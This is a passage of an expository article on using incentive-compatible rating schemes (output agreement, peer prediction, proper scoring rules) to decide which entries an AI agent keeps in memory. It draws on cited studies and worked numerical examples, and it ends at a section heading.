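# Incentive-compatible feedback for deciding what an AI agent remembers

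## How ratings decide what an agent remembers

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads the current situation, including the result of its last action, and picks the next action, such as running a command or sending a message. The model retains nothing between tasks, so the program writes information to an external store, called the agent's memory, and reads it back in later tasks.

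Some agents use ratings to decide what to remember. Users or other agents report whether a stored item helped, and a formula uses those reports to decide whether to keep or drop it. Anyone who can manipulate the reports can therefore manipulate what the agent remembers. Game theorists have studied the underlying problem for human raters, asking how to pay for ratings so that a rater earns the most by being honest when nobody can check the ratings against the truth. Feedback collected under such a payment rule is called incentive-compatible.

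### Writing, retrieving, acting

A memory entry is one stored item that the agent can retrieve later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a loop in which the agent writes entries, manages them (merging duplicates, resolving contradictions, deleting) and reads them back. An entry may record a single event, state a general fact or hold a reusable procedure. For instance, if a user corrects the date format on three separate days, the agent may combine the three events into one fact, that this user wants the day before the month. Du's example of an agent without memory is a debugging assistant that retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

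Retrieval usually works by similarity. The program converts the new task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. It then fetches the few entries whose embeddings are closest to the task's. This step doesn't check whether an entry is correct, so a wrong fix for a build error can match the error as closely as the right one.

The program then pastes the retrieved entries into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a minimal version in which the model lists the files in a memory folder, judges from the filenames which ones matter, and reads them, so that their contents come before the task. These entries steer the model because its output depends on everything in its context, and a finished solution to a near-identical problem is easy to imitate.

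Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this imitation and called it experience-following. The more closely the retrieved entries resembled a new task, the more closely the agent's output resembled the outputs in those entries. This helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the program stores the new result too, the agent may retrieve two bad examples instead of one on the next similar task.

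Some entries influence an agent's behaviour much more than others, though. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, replayed agents' decisions with and without 2,785 candidate entries and found that most hardly changed the probabilities of the next type of action. An entry can also change behaviour without improving it. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave a coding agent 99 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 23 with no memory and between 22 and 24 with a summary or transcript of a past run, even when given the run known to be relevant. The full transcript of that run cut the agent's work from 70 turns to 50 but raised the number of patches that would not apply from 7 to 11. The agent did better with a short structured document, solving 27.6% of tasks against 24.9% over three repeats, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

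### A rating gate, step by step

A rating gate is a rule that uses ratings to admit, rank or delete memory entries. One such entry might tell the agent to fix a build error by pinning a package to an older version.

After finishing a task, an agent typically proposes a memory entry by writing down what it did. Many systems then screen these candidates without asking any user. For example, the system in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate on likely usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content, and admits it if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

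When another task hits the same error, the agent retrieves the fix and applies it, and the build passes or fails. A rater is a person or AI agent who reports whether the entry was good. The signal is what the rater privately observed, here "worked" or "failed".

Then the rater submits a report, which may not match the signal, and the gate receives only the report. Reports come in several forms. Mem0's *Feedback Mechanism*, part of a commercial memory product, accepts POSITIVE, NEGATIVE or VERY_NEGATIVE on a single entry, with an optional reason. Its documentation contains no mention of a reward for the rater and no formula for combining ratings. *MindMemOS* (2026) detects corrections that users make in ordinary conversation and turns them into additions, updates or deletions. In *TAME* (2026), the rater is a language model that gives each entry a score between 0 and 1 for its influence on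 the outcome.

Finally the gate decides. The formula that turns all reports on an entry into a decision is the aggregation rule, and Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, give an unusually explicit one. Each entry starts with a forecast *u*₀ of its usefulness, which counts as much as *k* observations. Every confirmation counts 1 and every correction 0. After *n* observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the entry's index is

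$$u = \frac{k\,u_0 + (o_1 + \dots + o_n)}{k + n}$$

and the agent gets to see a retrieved entry only if *u* reaches a threshold. Entries below the threshold stay in the store, out of use.

Such a rule can be very sensitive to a single report. Suppose *u*₀ is 0.5, *k* is 4 and the threshold is 0.45. If the first user to try the fix reports a failure, the index drops from 0.5 to 2/5 = 0.4 and the agent stops using the fix. An unused entry gathers no further observations, as Chen and Paracha acknowledge, so one unlucky or dishonest report may permanently exclude a good fix. A larger *k* would make the gate steadier, but slower to react to a fix that really is broken. Chen and Paracha also concede that when several entries are in the context together, all of them share the credit or blame for one outcome. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a similar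 method, which credits a lesson retrieved before a success, debits one retrieved before a failure, and makes persistently harmful lessons eligible for eviction.

These formulas combine ratings but don't reward raters. A separate reward rule gives each rater money, points or reputation depending on their report and often on what other raters reported. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse, and most of the game theory concerns only the reward rule. Either can fail even when the other is sound. If a reward rule gets all 100 raters to report honestly, and 80 report that a fix "worked" while 20 report that it "failed", an aggregation rule that requires 90% approval will still discard the fix. If the aggregation rule instead uses a sensible 60% threshold but the reward rule pays raters a bonus for each approval, every entry will pass, including broken ones.

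### What good selection is worth

Using ratings to decide what to store would be pointless if agents did equally well by storing everything. Xiong and colleagues tested this with three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records (2,392 tasks). AgentDriver predicts a path for a self-driving car (2,000 cases). The third, built on the CIC-IoT dataset, identifies types of network attack (1,200 cases).

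Each agent began with a small memory of 100 or 180 entries and then ran under four policies. The fixed policy never added anything. The add-all policy stored every result. The coarse policy stored a result if a language model approved it. For EHRAgent, the approval was just the agent's own signal that the task was finished. The strict policy stored a result only if a "human" evaluator approved it.

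| Policy | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success rate | CIC-IoT agent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Fixed memory | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Coarse selection | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict selection | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents, though on network attacks the difference from a fixed memory was negligible. Strict selection was the best for all three, and on health records it was nearly three times as accurate as add-all, with a store less than half the size. The coarse row matters most for anyone planning to rely on ratings. A crude judge was far better than none on health records, but on driving it left the agent performing worse than if it had added nothing.

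Xiong and colleagues found the same split when they tested deletion. They removed entries that the agent had retrieved several times with poor average results, which is close to what a rating gate does. This raised the network-attack agent's score from 63.33% to 67.67% with the strict evaluator but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% with the coarse one, probably because the coarse evaluator gave useful entries low ratings.

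Xiong and colleagues simulated the strict human evaluator by comparing each result with the known correct answer. They used a string match for health records and network attacks, and a limit on the distance from the true path for driving. The bottom row of the table therefore shows the benefit of a nearly perfect gate. It doesn't show how close real ratings would come, and real raters get tired, guess, and sometimes have reasons to lie.

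Newer evidence also favours selection. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, Yin and colleagues' agent succeeded 61.19% of the time without memory, 73.38% when it kept every candidate entry, and 96.27% when it kept only those that passed a test. Keeping every entry beat having no memory here, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that it did worse than a small memory of mostly known-good entries. The baselines differ, so the two results don't conflict. Yin and colleagues' test used no ratings either. It replayed the decision each entry came from and checked whether the entry pushed the agent in the right direction. Where a trusted test like that is easy to run, it makes sense to use it instead of ratings. The rating problem arises where only the people and agents who used an entry can report whether it helped.

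### One user's memory and everyone's

Much agent memory is private. It holds one user's preferences and history, and only that user rates it. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a user's corrections to rewrite a plain-language policy on what is worth storing. After ten weeks of explicit feedback, the policy scored 95% on the paper's scale for matching the user's intended preferences, yet the model left out only about a fifth of the irrelevant details. The problem was the model's failure to follow the policy, not dishonest ratings. Users who misrate their own memory mostly harm themselves, and other people's ratings can't be used to check theirs, because one person's opinion is no evidence of whether another prefers tabs to spaces.

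Shared memory is a store in which some users or agents write entries that others can retrieve. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep preferences with their owner and put reusable procedures in a common pool. Across four models, pooling procedures raised the share of correct steps in web navigation by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points compared with using each user's own memory. Sharing preferences as well tended to reduce performance. On a coding benchmark, one model's score fell from 57.63 to 50.05.

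Comparing raters also makes sense for procedures, because twenty strangers can try the same fix and what they each observe depends on whether it works. The stakes are higher too, since a false entry in a shared store reaches everyone who retrieves it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists shared stores among the channels through which poisoned content spreads. Sharing an entry that only one person ever tries doesn't help with rating it, because there are no other ratings to compare.

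### Careless, reward-seeking and adversarial raters

A careless rater reports on a fix without trying it properly, so the report has little or nothing to do with the signal. The rater need not mean any harm, since trying a fix properly may take ten minutes and approving it takes one click. If 60 of 100 raters approve a broken fix out of habit, a majority rule keeps it although nobody saw it work.

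A reward-seeking rater has no stake in the entry and submits whatever report earns the largest reward. Reward rules are designed for this kind of rater, who reports honestly when honesty earns the most. A well-designed rule can also make some careless raters attentive if the reward outweighs the effort of trying the fix.

An adversarial rater wants a wrong outcome, such as the agent keeping a harmful fix or deleting a sound one. No payment formula changes what this rater reports. Only the aggregation rule, or limits on who may rate and how much each rating counts, can contain the damage.

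Many raters will care about both the reward for rating and whether the entry is kept. For example, a vendor rating a fix that installs its own package may want the reward but want the sale more. An outside gain is anything a rater earns from an entry's survival or removal, apart from what the reward rule pays. When a rater has an outside gain from rating dishonestly, honesty depends on whether the reward for an honest rating is larger.

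### What "honesty pays" means

A rater's strategy specifies what to report after seeing "worked" and what to report after seeing "failed". For example, a rater could always report the signal they saw, or approve everything. A set of strategies, one for each rater, is an equilibrium if no rater can gain by changing only their own strategy.

This definition is weak because it only requires honest rating to be an equilibrium. If every rater earns a flat dollar per report, honest rating by everyone is an equilibrium because nobody can earn more by lying, but so is approving everything or rating by coin toss. A useful reward rule has to make the honest report strictly better for the rater than the alternatives.

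Incentive compatibility, an idea that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, has two main forms. In the stronger form, honesty is a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. The weaker form guarantees this only if the others are honest. Rules that score raters against each other mostly offer the weaker form, because an honest rater can score poorly when the others lie.

A simple majority vote between two options has the stronger property because nobody gains by voting against the option they want. But the vote reveals only preferences, and a rating gate depends on accurate reports of what raters observed. The vendor who wants the fix kept will sincerely vote to keep it, whether or not it worked.

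### A hundred raters and one fix

We can compare the reward rules using one example with fixed numbers. A hundred raters each try the same stored software fix. Before trying it, each has a 2/3 chance of seeing "worked". A rater who saw "worked" expects any given peer to have seen "worked" with probability 0.8. A rater who saw "failed" expects a peer to have seen "failed" with probability 0.6 and "worked" with probability 0.4.

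Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of each combination for a pair of raters. For example, both see "worked" with probability 2/3 × 0.8 = 8/15.

| | Peer saw "worked" | Peer saw "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater saw "worked" | 8/15 | 2/15 |
| Rater saw "failed" | 2/15 | 3/15 |

One simple set of assumptions gives these numbers, though others would too. With probability 5/6 the fix is sound, and it then works for 80% of the people who try it; it fails for the rest because of something unusual in their setups. With probability 1/6 it is broken and works for nobody. The overall chance of "worked" is therefore 5/6 × 0.8 = 2/3. A rater who sees the fix work knows that it is sound, and so expects a peer to succeed with probability 0.8. If it fails, the rater can't tell whether the fix is broken or their own setup is unusual. These two explanations are equally likely, at 1/6 each, so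 the chance that a peer succeeded is half of 0.8, or 0.4.

Before trying the fix, every rater puts a peer's chance of success at 2/3. Afterwards, a rater who saw it succeed raises that estimate to 0.8, and one who saw it fail lowers it to 0.4. The operator of the memory never observes the fix running on anyone's machine, but a reward rule can use these changes in expectations. Even a rater who saw a failure thinks it fairly likely that a given peer saw a success, which will matter when payment depends on agreeing with that peer.

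The example also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the aggregation rule, not just the payment formula. Suppose the fix is sound and a simple majority decides. If all 100 raters are honest, about 80 approve. If 38 of them are instead adversaries who always report "failed", the remaining 62 supply only about 50 approvals on average (62 × 0.8 = 49.6), so the sound fix is more likely than not to miss its majority, whatever the size of the reward.

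All of this assumes that the raters have a common prior, meaning that all hundred start from the same known probabilities and update them in the same way. Actual users of a shared memory will have only a rough idea of how often stored fixes work, and they will disagree about it. Some reward rules depend on a common prior much more than others do.

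## Output agreement: rewarding raters for giving the same answer

The simplest way to reward raters whose answers nobody can check is to pay them for agreeing. Under output agreement, the operator compares the reports of two raters who tried the same entry. If both raters reported "worked", or both reported "failed", each gets a fixed reward, such as a dollar. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

### The ESP Game

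The rule comes from a computer game in which people labeled pictures for fun, at a time when software couldn't do it reliably. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes how the game paired strangers at random online and showed both the same image. Neither player could see what the other typed. Once both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on to the next image. The instructions told players only to think like their partner and type the same thing. Describing the image was the easiest way to match, even though the instructions didn't ask for it, because the image was all the two strangers had in common.

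In four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, and the labels were good. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 of the images, each with six of its labels, to 15 people who had never played. On average, these people said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that only 1.7% of the labels had nothing to do with the image. But the players were competing for points and had no stake in how an image was labeled.

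Von Ahn and Dabbish realised that players might all agree to type "a" for every image, but thought this unlikely because randomly paired strangers can't settle on a strategy beforehand. Google licensed the game and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, in August 2006. Within about a month, some players were entering words such as "abrasives", "carcinoma" and "congenita" whatever the picture showed. The game showed players their partner's guesses after each round, so the words spread from stranger to stranger until Google filtered them out in early 2007. A memory system that shows raters how others have voted would let them coordinate in the same way.

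Other players entered labels that were true but nearly useless. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) explain in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that a player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree". They also wrote a program that played Google Image Labeler without looking at the image. It used only the "off-limits" words, which earlier pairs had agreed on and the game no longer accepted. Given "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". The program matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word, so a match doesn't show that both players looked at the picture.

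The off-limits list was meant to push players towards more specific words, and it also made a fixed strategy like typing "a" harder to repeat. Such defences need a large vocabulary. In *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, Yu and Yan considered pictures that show either a cat or a dog. Once a pair has correctly agreed on "cat", that word goes off limits, and the next pair to see the picture can only agree on "dog", which is wrong. Von Ahn and Dabbish had also planned to detect cheats by how fast they agreed, but with two possible answers honest players are fast too. Both problems also arise when raters can only answer "worked" or "failed".

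### What both raters know

Waggoner and Chen (2014) showed in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that the rule can be relied on to collect what is common knowledge between raters. A fact is common knowledge between two raters if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Suppose they are shown a dachshund. If both can always tell a dog from other animals, and this is itself common knowledge, then "dog" is common knowledge, but "dachshund" isn't if one of them can't recognise the breed.

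Waggoner and Chen proved that, for any question and anything the raters know, output agreement has an equilibrium in which both raters give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Their reports may leave out anything that only one of them knows. Suppose a security engineer tries the stored fix from the running example, which pins a package to an older version. The build passes, but the engineer notices that the older version has a known security hole. Most peers will have seen only that the build passed, so the engineer earns the dollar by reporting "worked".

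Even "the build passed" isn't common knowledge among the hundred raters, because none of them sees what happened on anyone else's machine. They share only the starting odds, which give "worked" a probability of 2/3. So in the equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen guarantee, everyone reports "worked" regardless of what they saw. Honest rating may also be an equilibrium, depending on the numbers.

### When honesty pays

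In the running example, honest reporting is an equilibrium. A rater who saw "failed" expects an honest peer to report "failed" with probability 0.6, so an honest report earns 60 cents on average and a lie earns 40. A rater who saw "worked" expects 80 cents from an honest report and 20 from a lie.

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, give the general condition. Each signal must make the rater think that a peer is more likely to have seen the same thing than the opposite:

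$$\Pr[\text{peer saw worked} \mid \text{worked}] > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\text{peer saw failed} \mid \text{failed}] > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The rule still gives raters little reason to try the fix. Two honest raters match with probability 8/15 + 3/15 = 11/15, so each expects to earn about 73 cents. A rater who approves the fix without trying it matches an honest peer with probability 2/3 and expects about 67 cents, so ten minutes of testing earns about 7 cents more.

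### When failures are rare

Suppose 90% of raters see "worked", and a rater who saw "failed" still expects a peer to report "worked" with probability 0.6. The table gives the average reward for each report when the peer is honest.

| | Rater reports "worked" | Rater reports "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, rater saw "worked" | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Running example, rater saw "failed" | $0.40 | $0.60 |
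| Rare failures, rater saw "worked" | $0.93 | $0.07 |
| Rare failures, rater saw "failed" | $0.60 | $0.40 |

In the last row, the rater earns 20 cents more by lying than by being honest. The rater has no grudge and nothing else to gain from lying, and just thinks the failure was probably unusual.

These are the reports a memory gate most needs. The numbers fit a store in which 1 fix in 28 is broken for everyone and the others each work for 14 people out of 15. A single observed failure raises the chance that a given fix is broken from under 4% to about 36%. But the rater who saw the failure still thinks it more likely than not that a peer succeeded, and so reports "worked".

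If the fix is broken, all 100 raters see it fail. Each thinks the others probably succeeded, and so reports "worked". The gate receives 100 approvals, and no aggregation rule can recover the truth from them. Raters who expect their peers to lie have even more reason to lie themselves.

Here too, a rater with honest peers earns less by testing the fix and reporting honestly (88 cents on average) than by approving it untested (90 cents).

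The problem gets worse as the share of broken fixes in memory falls. In the running example, a sound fix works for 80% of people and 1/6 of fixes are broken. If the broken share falls below 3/28, or about 11%, and nothing else changes, a rater who sees a failure does better by reporting "worked". An operator who screens new entries carefully before storing them could easily push the share below that level, and raters would then stop reporting the broken entries that slipped through.

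One remedy is to pay more for agreeing on the rarer answer. With rare failures, honesty becomes an equilibrium again if a match on "failed" pays between $1.50 and $14 while a match on "worked" still pays $1. Below $1.50, raters who saw a failure still prefer to hide it, and above $14, raters who saw a success prefer to report a failure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about words. In its model, when players care only about matching quickly, putting in little effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium. When they prefer to match on rare words, typing the rarest first is an equilibrium.

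Google tried this by awarding 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a word was. Robertson and colleagues found that the points were only weakly related to how rare the words were. When they told their program to maximise points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time. To set the bonus properly, the operator needs some idea of how often each answer occurs, which plain output agreement doesn't require.

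### Experts and borderline cases

Raters also differ in how much they can see, and Waggoner and Chen give an example in which this leads both raters to the wrong answer. Their example can be adapted to a stored fix that is sound with probability 0.40, has a subtle fault with probability 0.35 and has an obvious fault with probability 0.25. An expert's test detects both kinds of fault but doesn't show which kind it has found. A novice notices only the obvious kind.

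A novice who sees nothing wrong thinks the fix is slightly more likely to be sound than faulty (0.40/0.75 = 0.53) and approves it. An expert who finds a fault knows that the novice has probably missed it (0.35/0.60 = 0.58), so the expert approves the fix too. Once the novice works out that the expert approves everything, the novice does best by approving even a fix with an obvious fault. Both then approve every fix, although 60% are faulty.

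Other formulas can do better than this, but only by assuming something about what raters know. Waggoner and Chen proved that without such an assumption, a reward rule with no access to the truth cannot guarantee a strict equilibrium (one in which any rater who deviates would lose by it) that draws on more than common knowledge. In their proof, one rater is informed and the others have observed nothing. The others' reports don't vary with the truth, so the report that earns the informed rater the highest reward is the same in every situation.

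Frongillo and colleagues found another difficulty, which arises when raters must reduce a detailed observation to one of two answers. A build may pass with new warnings, or only on the second attempt, and the rater must decide whether it "worked". In their main example, each rater observes a number that is the sum of a shared quality and individual noise, each drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. Raters are supposed to approve when their number is above a threshold.

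Honest rating is an equilibrium when the threshold is 0, but not when it is 0.1. A rater who observes 0.11 should then approve, but thinks a peer has only a 0.48 chance of being above 0.1, and so does better by rejecting. When raters just above the threshold start rejecting, the effective threshold rises to, say, 0.13. Raters just above 0.13 then have the same reason to reject, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone rejects everything. If the threshold starts below 0, it falls until everyone approves everything. In a store where most fixes work, the threshold between "worked" and "failed" is probably below the middle, so raters are more likely to drift towards approval.

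The size of this effect in practice is uncertain because it depends on raters noticing small differences in their chances of a match. Someone who rates a fix with one click may never think about those chances. People who rate hundreds of entries for money have more reason to, as do AI agents trained to maximise the reward.

### What the rule has in its favour

Output agreement is easy to run. The formula uses only the two raters' reports, so the operator doesn't need to estimate how often fixes work or model what raters observe. Raters click once, so a product that already collects positive and negative feedback could add the rule without changing its interface. Raters can also understand the rule immediately, which matters because an incentive has little effect on people who can't tell what it rewards. Frongillo and colleagues attribute output agreement's continued popularity to this simplicity.

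The rule also works for answers more detailed than "worked" or "failed". In Waggoner and Chen's general version, the reward falls as the distance between two answers grows. For example, two people who transcribe the same recording could earn a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. Raters of a memory entry could report how many minutes a fix saved them.

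Raters also do not have to agree on exact probabilities, as long as each estimate is above one half. In the running example, one rater might put the chance that a peer also saw a failure at 0.55 and another at 0.7, and both would do best by reporting the failure if they expect their peers to be honest. This makes the rule a reasonable choice for entries that fail often, such as fixes that an agent has just written and nobody has screened.

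The operator can pay raters without knowing how rare failures are, but needs to know this to interpret their reports. The lack of a prior is therefore a weakness when the store is well screened. If 98 out of 100 raters approve a fix, it may be excellent, or it may have failed for many of them who approved it because they expected everyone else to.

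## Peer prediction: paying a rating by how well it predicts another

Output agreement rewards misreporting when a rater who saw a fix fail still expects most others to have seen it work. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a payment rule for this situation, which they illustrate with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. Their rule, called peer prediction, uses each rating to forecast another rater's report and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast was.

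### From a click to a forecast

A rater tries the stored fix and clicks "worked" or "failed", as before. The system already has estimates of what share of fixes are sound and how often sound and broken fixes work. It uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the rater's report and calculate the chance that another rater of the same fix will report "worked". Then it picks another rater of that fix at random, the peer, and scores the forecast against the peer's report.

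In the running example, if a rater reports "worked", the system forecasts an 80% chance that another rater will report "worked" and a 20% chance of "failed". If the rater reports "failed", the forecast is 40% "worked" and 60% "failed". An honest rater would arrive at the same probabilities after trying the fix. The rater's report determines which forecast the system scores, and an honest report selects the one the rater believes.

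The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but does have to trust the system's arithmetic.

### Proper scoring rules

The formula that scores the forecast has to be chosen carefully, because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the system paid one dollar times the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so that a forecast of 80% "worked" earned 80 cents if the peer reported "worked" and 20 cents otherwise. Someone who believed the 80% would expect to earn 68 cents by reporting it, but 80 cents by claiming to be certain of "worked".

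A proper scoring rule sets the payment for a forecast so that forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less on average. A meteorologist's forecast can be scored this way against the next day's weather. Miller and colleagues used a peer's report in place of the weather.

Two such rules are common. Let $p_w$ and $p_f$ be the forecast probabilities of "worked" and "failed", and let $p_x$ be the one for whatever the peer actually reported. The logarithmic and quadratic rules pay

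$$\text{logarithmic: } \ln p_x \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic (Brier): } 2p_x - (p_w^2 + p_f^2)$$

To see why the Brier rule is proper, suppose the rater's real beliefs are $q_w$ and $q_f$. The expected payment is $2(q_w p_w + q_f p_f) - (p_w^2 + p_f^2)$, which can be rearranged as

$$(q_w^2 + q_f^2) - \left[(q_w - p_w)^2 + (q_f - p_f)^2\right]$$

The first bracket doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is the squared distance between forecast and belief, so it is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. Forecasting anything other than the real belief therefore costs money.

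For the logarithmic rule, the expected payment is $q_w \ln p_w + q_f \ln p_f$. Its slope with respect to $p_w$ is $q_w/p_w - q_f/p_f$, which is zero only when the forecast equals the belief. The expected payment decreases as the forecast moves away from the belief in either direction.

Miller and colleagues found no scoring rule that was clearly best overall. The logarithmic rule is simpler, but its penalty grows without bound as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. That is awkward for a well-screened store, where the system may give failure a probability near zero. The Brier payment always stays between −1 and 1.

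### The Brier rule in the running example

After a report of "worked", the forecast is a 0.8 chance that the peer reports "worked" and a 0.2 chance that the peer reports "failed". The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.68, so the rater earns 2 × 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.92 if the peer reports "worked" and 2 × 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.28 if the peer reports "failed". After a report of "failed", the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.52. The rater then earns 0.28 if the peer reports "worked" and 0.68 if the peer reports "failed".

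| | Peer reports "worked" | Peer reports "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "worked" | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Rater reports "failed" | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The payments come from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same probabilities. The average reward for each report comes from weighting its payments by the probabilities the rater assigns to an honest peer's reports.

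| | Honest report | Lie | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater saw "worked" | 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68 | 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Rater saw "failed" | 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 | 0.4 × 0.92 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.20 | 0.32 |

The margin is the same in both rows because lying lowers the rater's expected score by the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the same in either direction. Under the logarithmic rule, the margins differ slightly, at about 0.33 after a success and 0.38 after a failure.

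Output agreement also rewarded honesty with these numbers, but peer prediction does better when failures are rare. In the earlier case where 90% of raters see "worked", a rater who saw a failure still thinks a peer has a 60% chance of success, so lying scored better under output agreement. Under the Brier rule, reporting the failure earns an expected score of 0.52, and hiding it earns only 0.30. If a fix is broken for everyone, all 100 raters report that it failed.

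In that case, a report of "failed" earns more if the peer disagrees (0.68) than if the peer agrees (0.28), because the forecast behind it still gives a 60% chance that the peer will report "worked". A report of "worked" earns 0.99 if the peer agrees and −0.74 if the peer disagrees. A rater who saw a failure avoids reporting "worked" because that report would be scored as a 93% forecast of an outcome the rater considers only 60% likely.

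Under output agreement, borderline cases can make raters drift towards approving everything. Miller and colleagues also partly solved this problem. Suppose fixes are either good or bad, and better results are stronger evidence of a good one. The system can treat "worked" as a 75% belief that the fix is good and "failed" as a 25% belief. Under the Brier rule, raters expect a higher score from whichever of the two is closer to their own belief, so they should approve when they think the fix is more likely good than bad. If everyone does this, nobody gains by using a different threshold. Miller and colleagues left open whether the method extends to more than two kinds of product.

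### Paying for the ten minutes

A careless rater can still approve the fix without trying it. If each point is worth a dollar and the peer is honest, this earns 52 cents on average, while testing the fix and reporting honestly earns 63 cents. The difference of about 11 cents is larger than the 7 cents under output agreement, but few people would spend ten minutes to earn it.

Miller and colleagues multiply every payment by the same number, which keeps the honest report best and increases its advantage over the alternatives. If ten minutes of a rater's time is worth $2, the multiplier has to be about 19. A rater can then lose up to $5.25, so the operator may want to add that amount to every payment to prevent losses. The operator then pays about $17 on average for an honest rating based on a test that takes $2 of the rater's time.

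The operator can balance the budget by charging each rater the score of another rater whose payment they can't affect. But if all raters are equally well informed, each then earns nothing on average, so the scheme suits leaderboard points better than paid work.

### Whose odds?

The guarantee of honesty requires that the raters and the system have the same starting odds, that what one rater sees is related to what others see, that the peer is honest, and that raters care only about the reward.

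The first of these, the common prior, is the hardest for the operator to meet. Under the Brier rule, a rater expects a higher score from whichever forecast is closer to their own belief. In the running example, the two forecasts give a peer an 80% or 40% chance of reporting "worked", so the dividing line is 60%. A rater who puts that chance above 60% will report "worked" even after seeing the fix fail.

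Suppose the operator improves the screening of new entries, and raters notice, but the payment formula still assumes that 1 fix in 6 is broken. Once the true share of broken fixes falls below 1 in 16, a rater who sees a failure expects a peer to succeed more than 60% of the time, and so hides the failure. The gate then no longer receives reports of the remaining broken fixes, just as under output agreement. Updating the formula restores honest reporting, but if 1 fix in 20 is broken, the margin is 0.056 instead of 0.32.

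Small errors in the prior do less harm. *It Takes Two* (2024), which uses peer prediction to pay people who check blockchain computations, proves that the incentive to be honest remains when the prior is inaccurate, as long as the error stays within a bound proportional to the margin. A store with few broken fixes has a small margin, so its operator needs more accurate figures.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the odds from past ratings, by counting how many products ended up with about 10% approval, how many with 20%, and so on. This works if the past ratings were honest. If users of a memory store have been approving fixes out of habit, the system will estimate that nearly all fixes work and base its payments on that estimate.

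Raters may also know something that the system doesn't. Suppose a fix fails on Windows but works on Linux, and a Windows user knows that most other raters use Linux. After seeing the fix fail, this user still expects the peer to succeed and does better by approving it. The system could keep separate odds for each operating system, which gives the operator more to model, or ask raters for such information before they try the fix, which gives them more to fill in. Miller and colleagues' paper describes both remedies for a review panel on which an economist can guess what the computer scientists will think.

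### What one result reveals about another

Peer prediction also works only if a rater's signal changes what the rater expects a peer to report, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Without it, either report leads to the same forecast and earns the same amount, so raters have no reason to test anything or report honestly. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes AI agents making this mistake when they designed a scheme to reward honest grading. The scheme scored graders against a number constructed to be independent of what they had observed, and the project's reviewer rejected it.

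Raters have only a weak incentive when one rating barely predicts another. The Brier margin is proportional to the square of the gap between the two forecasts, so halving the gap from 40 percentage points to 20 cuts the margin from 0.32 to 0.08. In a memory store, the gap would be small for a fix whose success depends mostly on each user's setup, and the gate would receive ratings that raters had little reason to get right.

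The relation can also disappear as ratings come in. In the running example, a broken fix works for nobody, so one honest report of "worked" proves that the fix is sound. If the system publishes that report, every later rater gives a peer an 80% chance of success, whatever happened on their own machine. The system would then pay the same for either report if it updated its forecasts, and would favour approval even after a failure if it kept the old ones. Miller and colleagues describe a version in which raters report in turn and see earlier reports, but in this example the operator would have to hide reports until the whole batch was in. Raters would also have no incentive to report honestly if a sound fix later broke, because everyone would still be sure that it worked.

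Raters' observations can also be related because the raters make the same errors. Two copies of the same language model, for example, may misread a log in the same way. Each copy's honest report then predicts the other's well and earns a good reward, but the gate receives the same mistake from both.

### Dishonest peers and other motives

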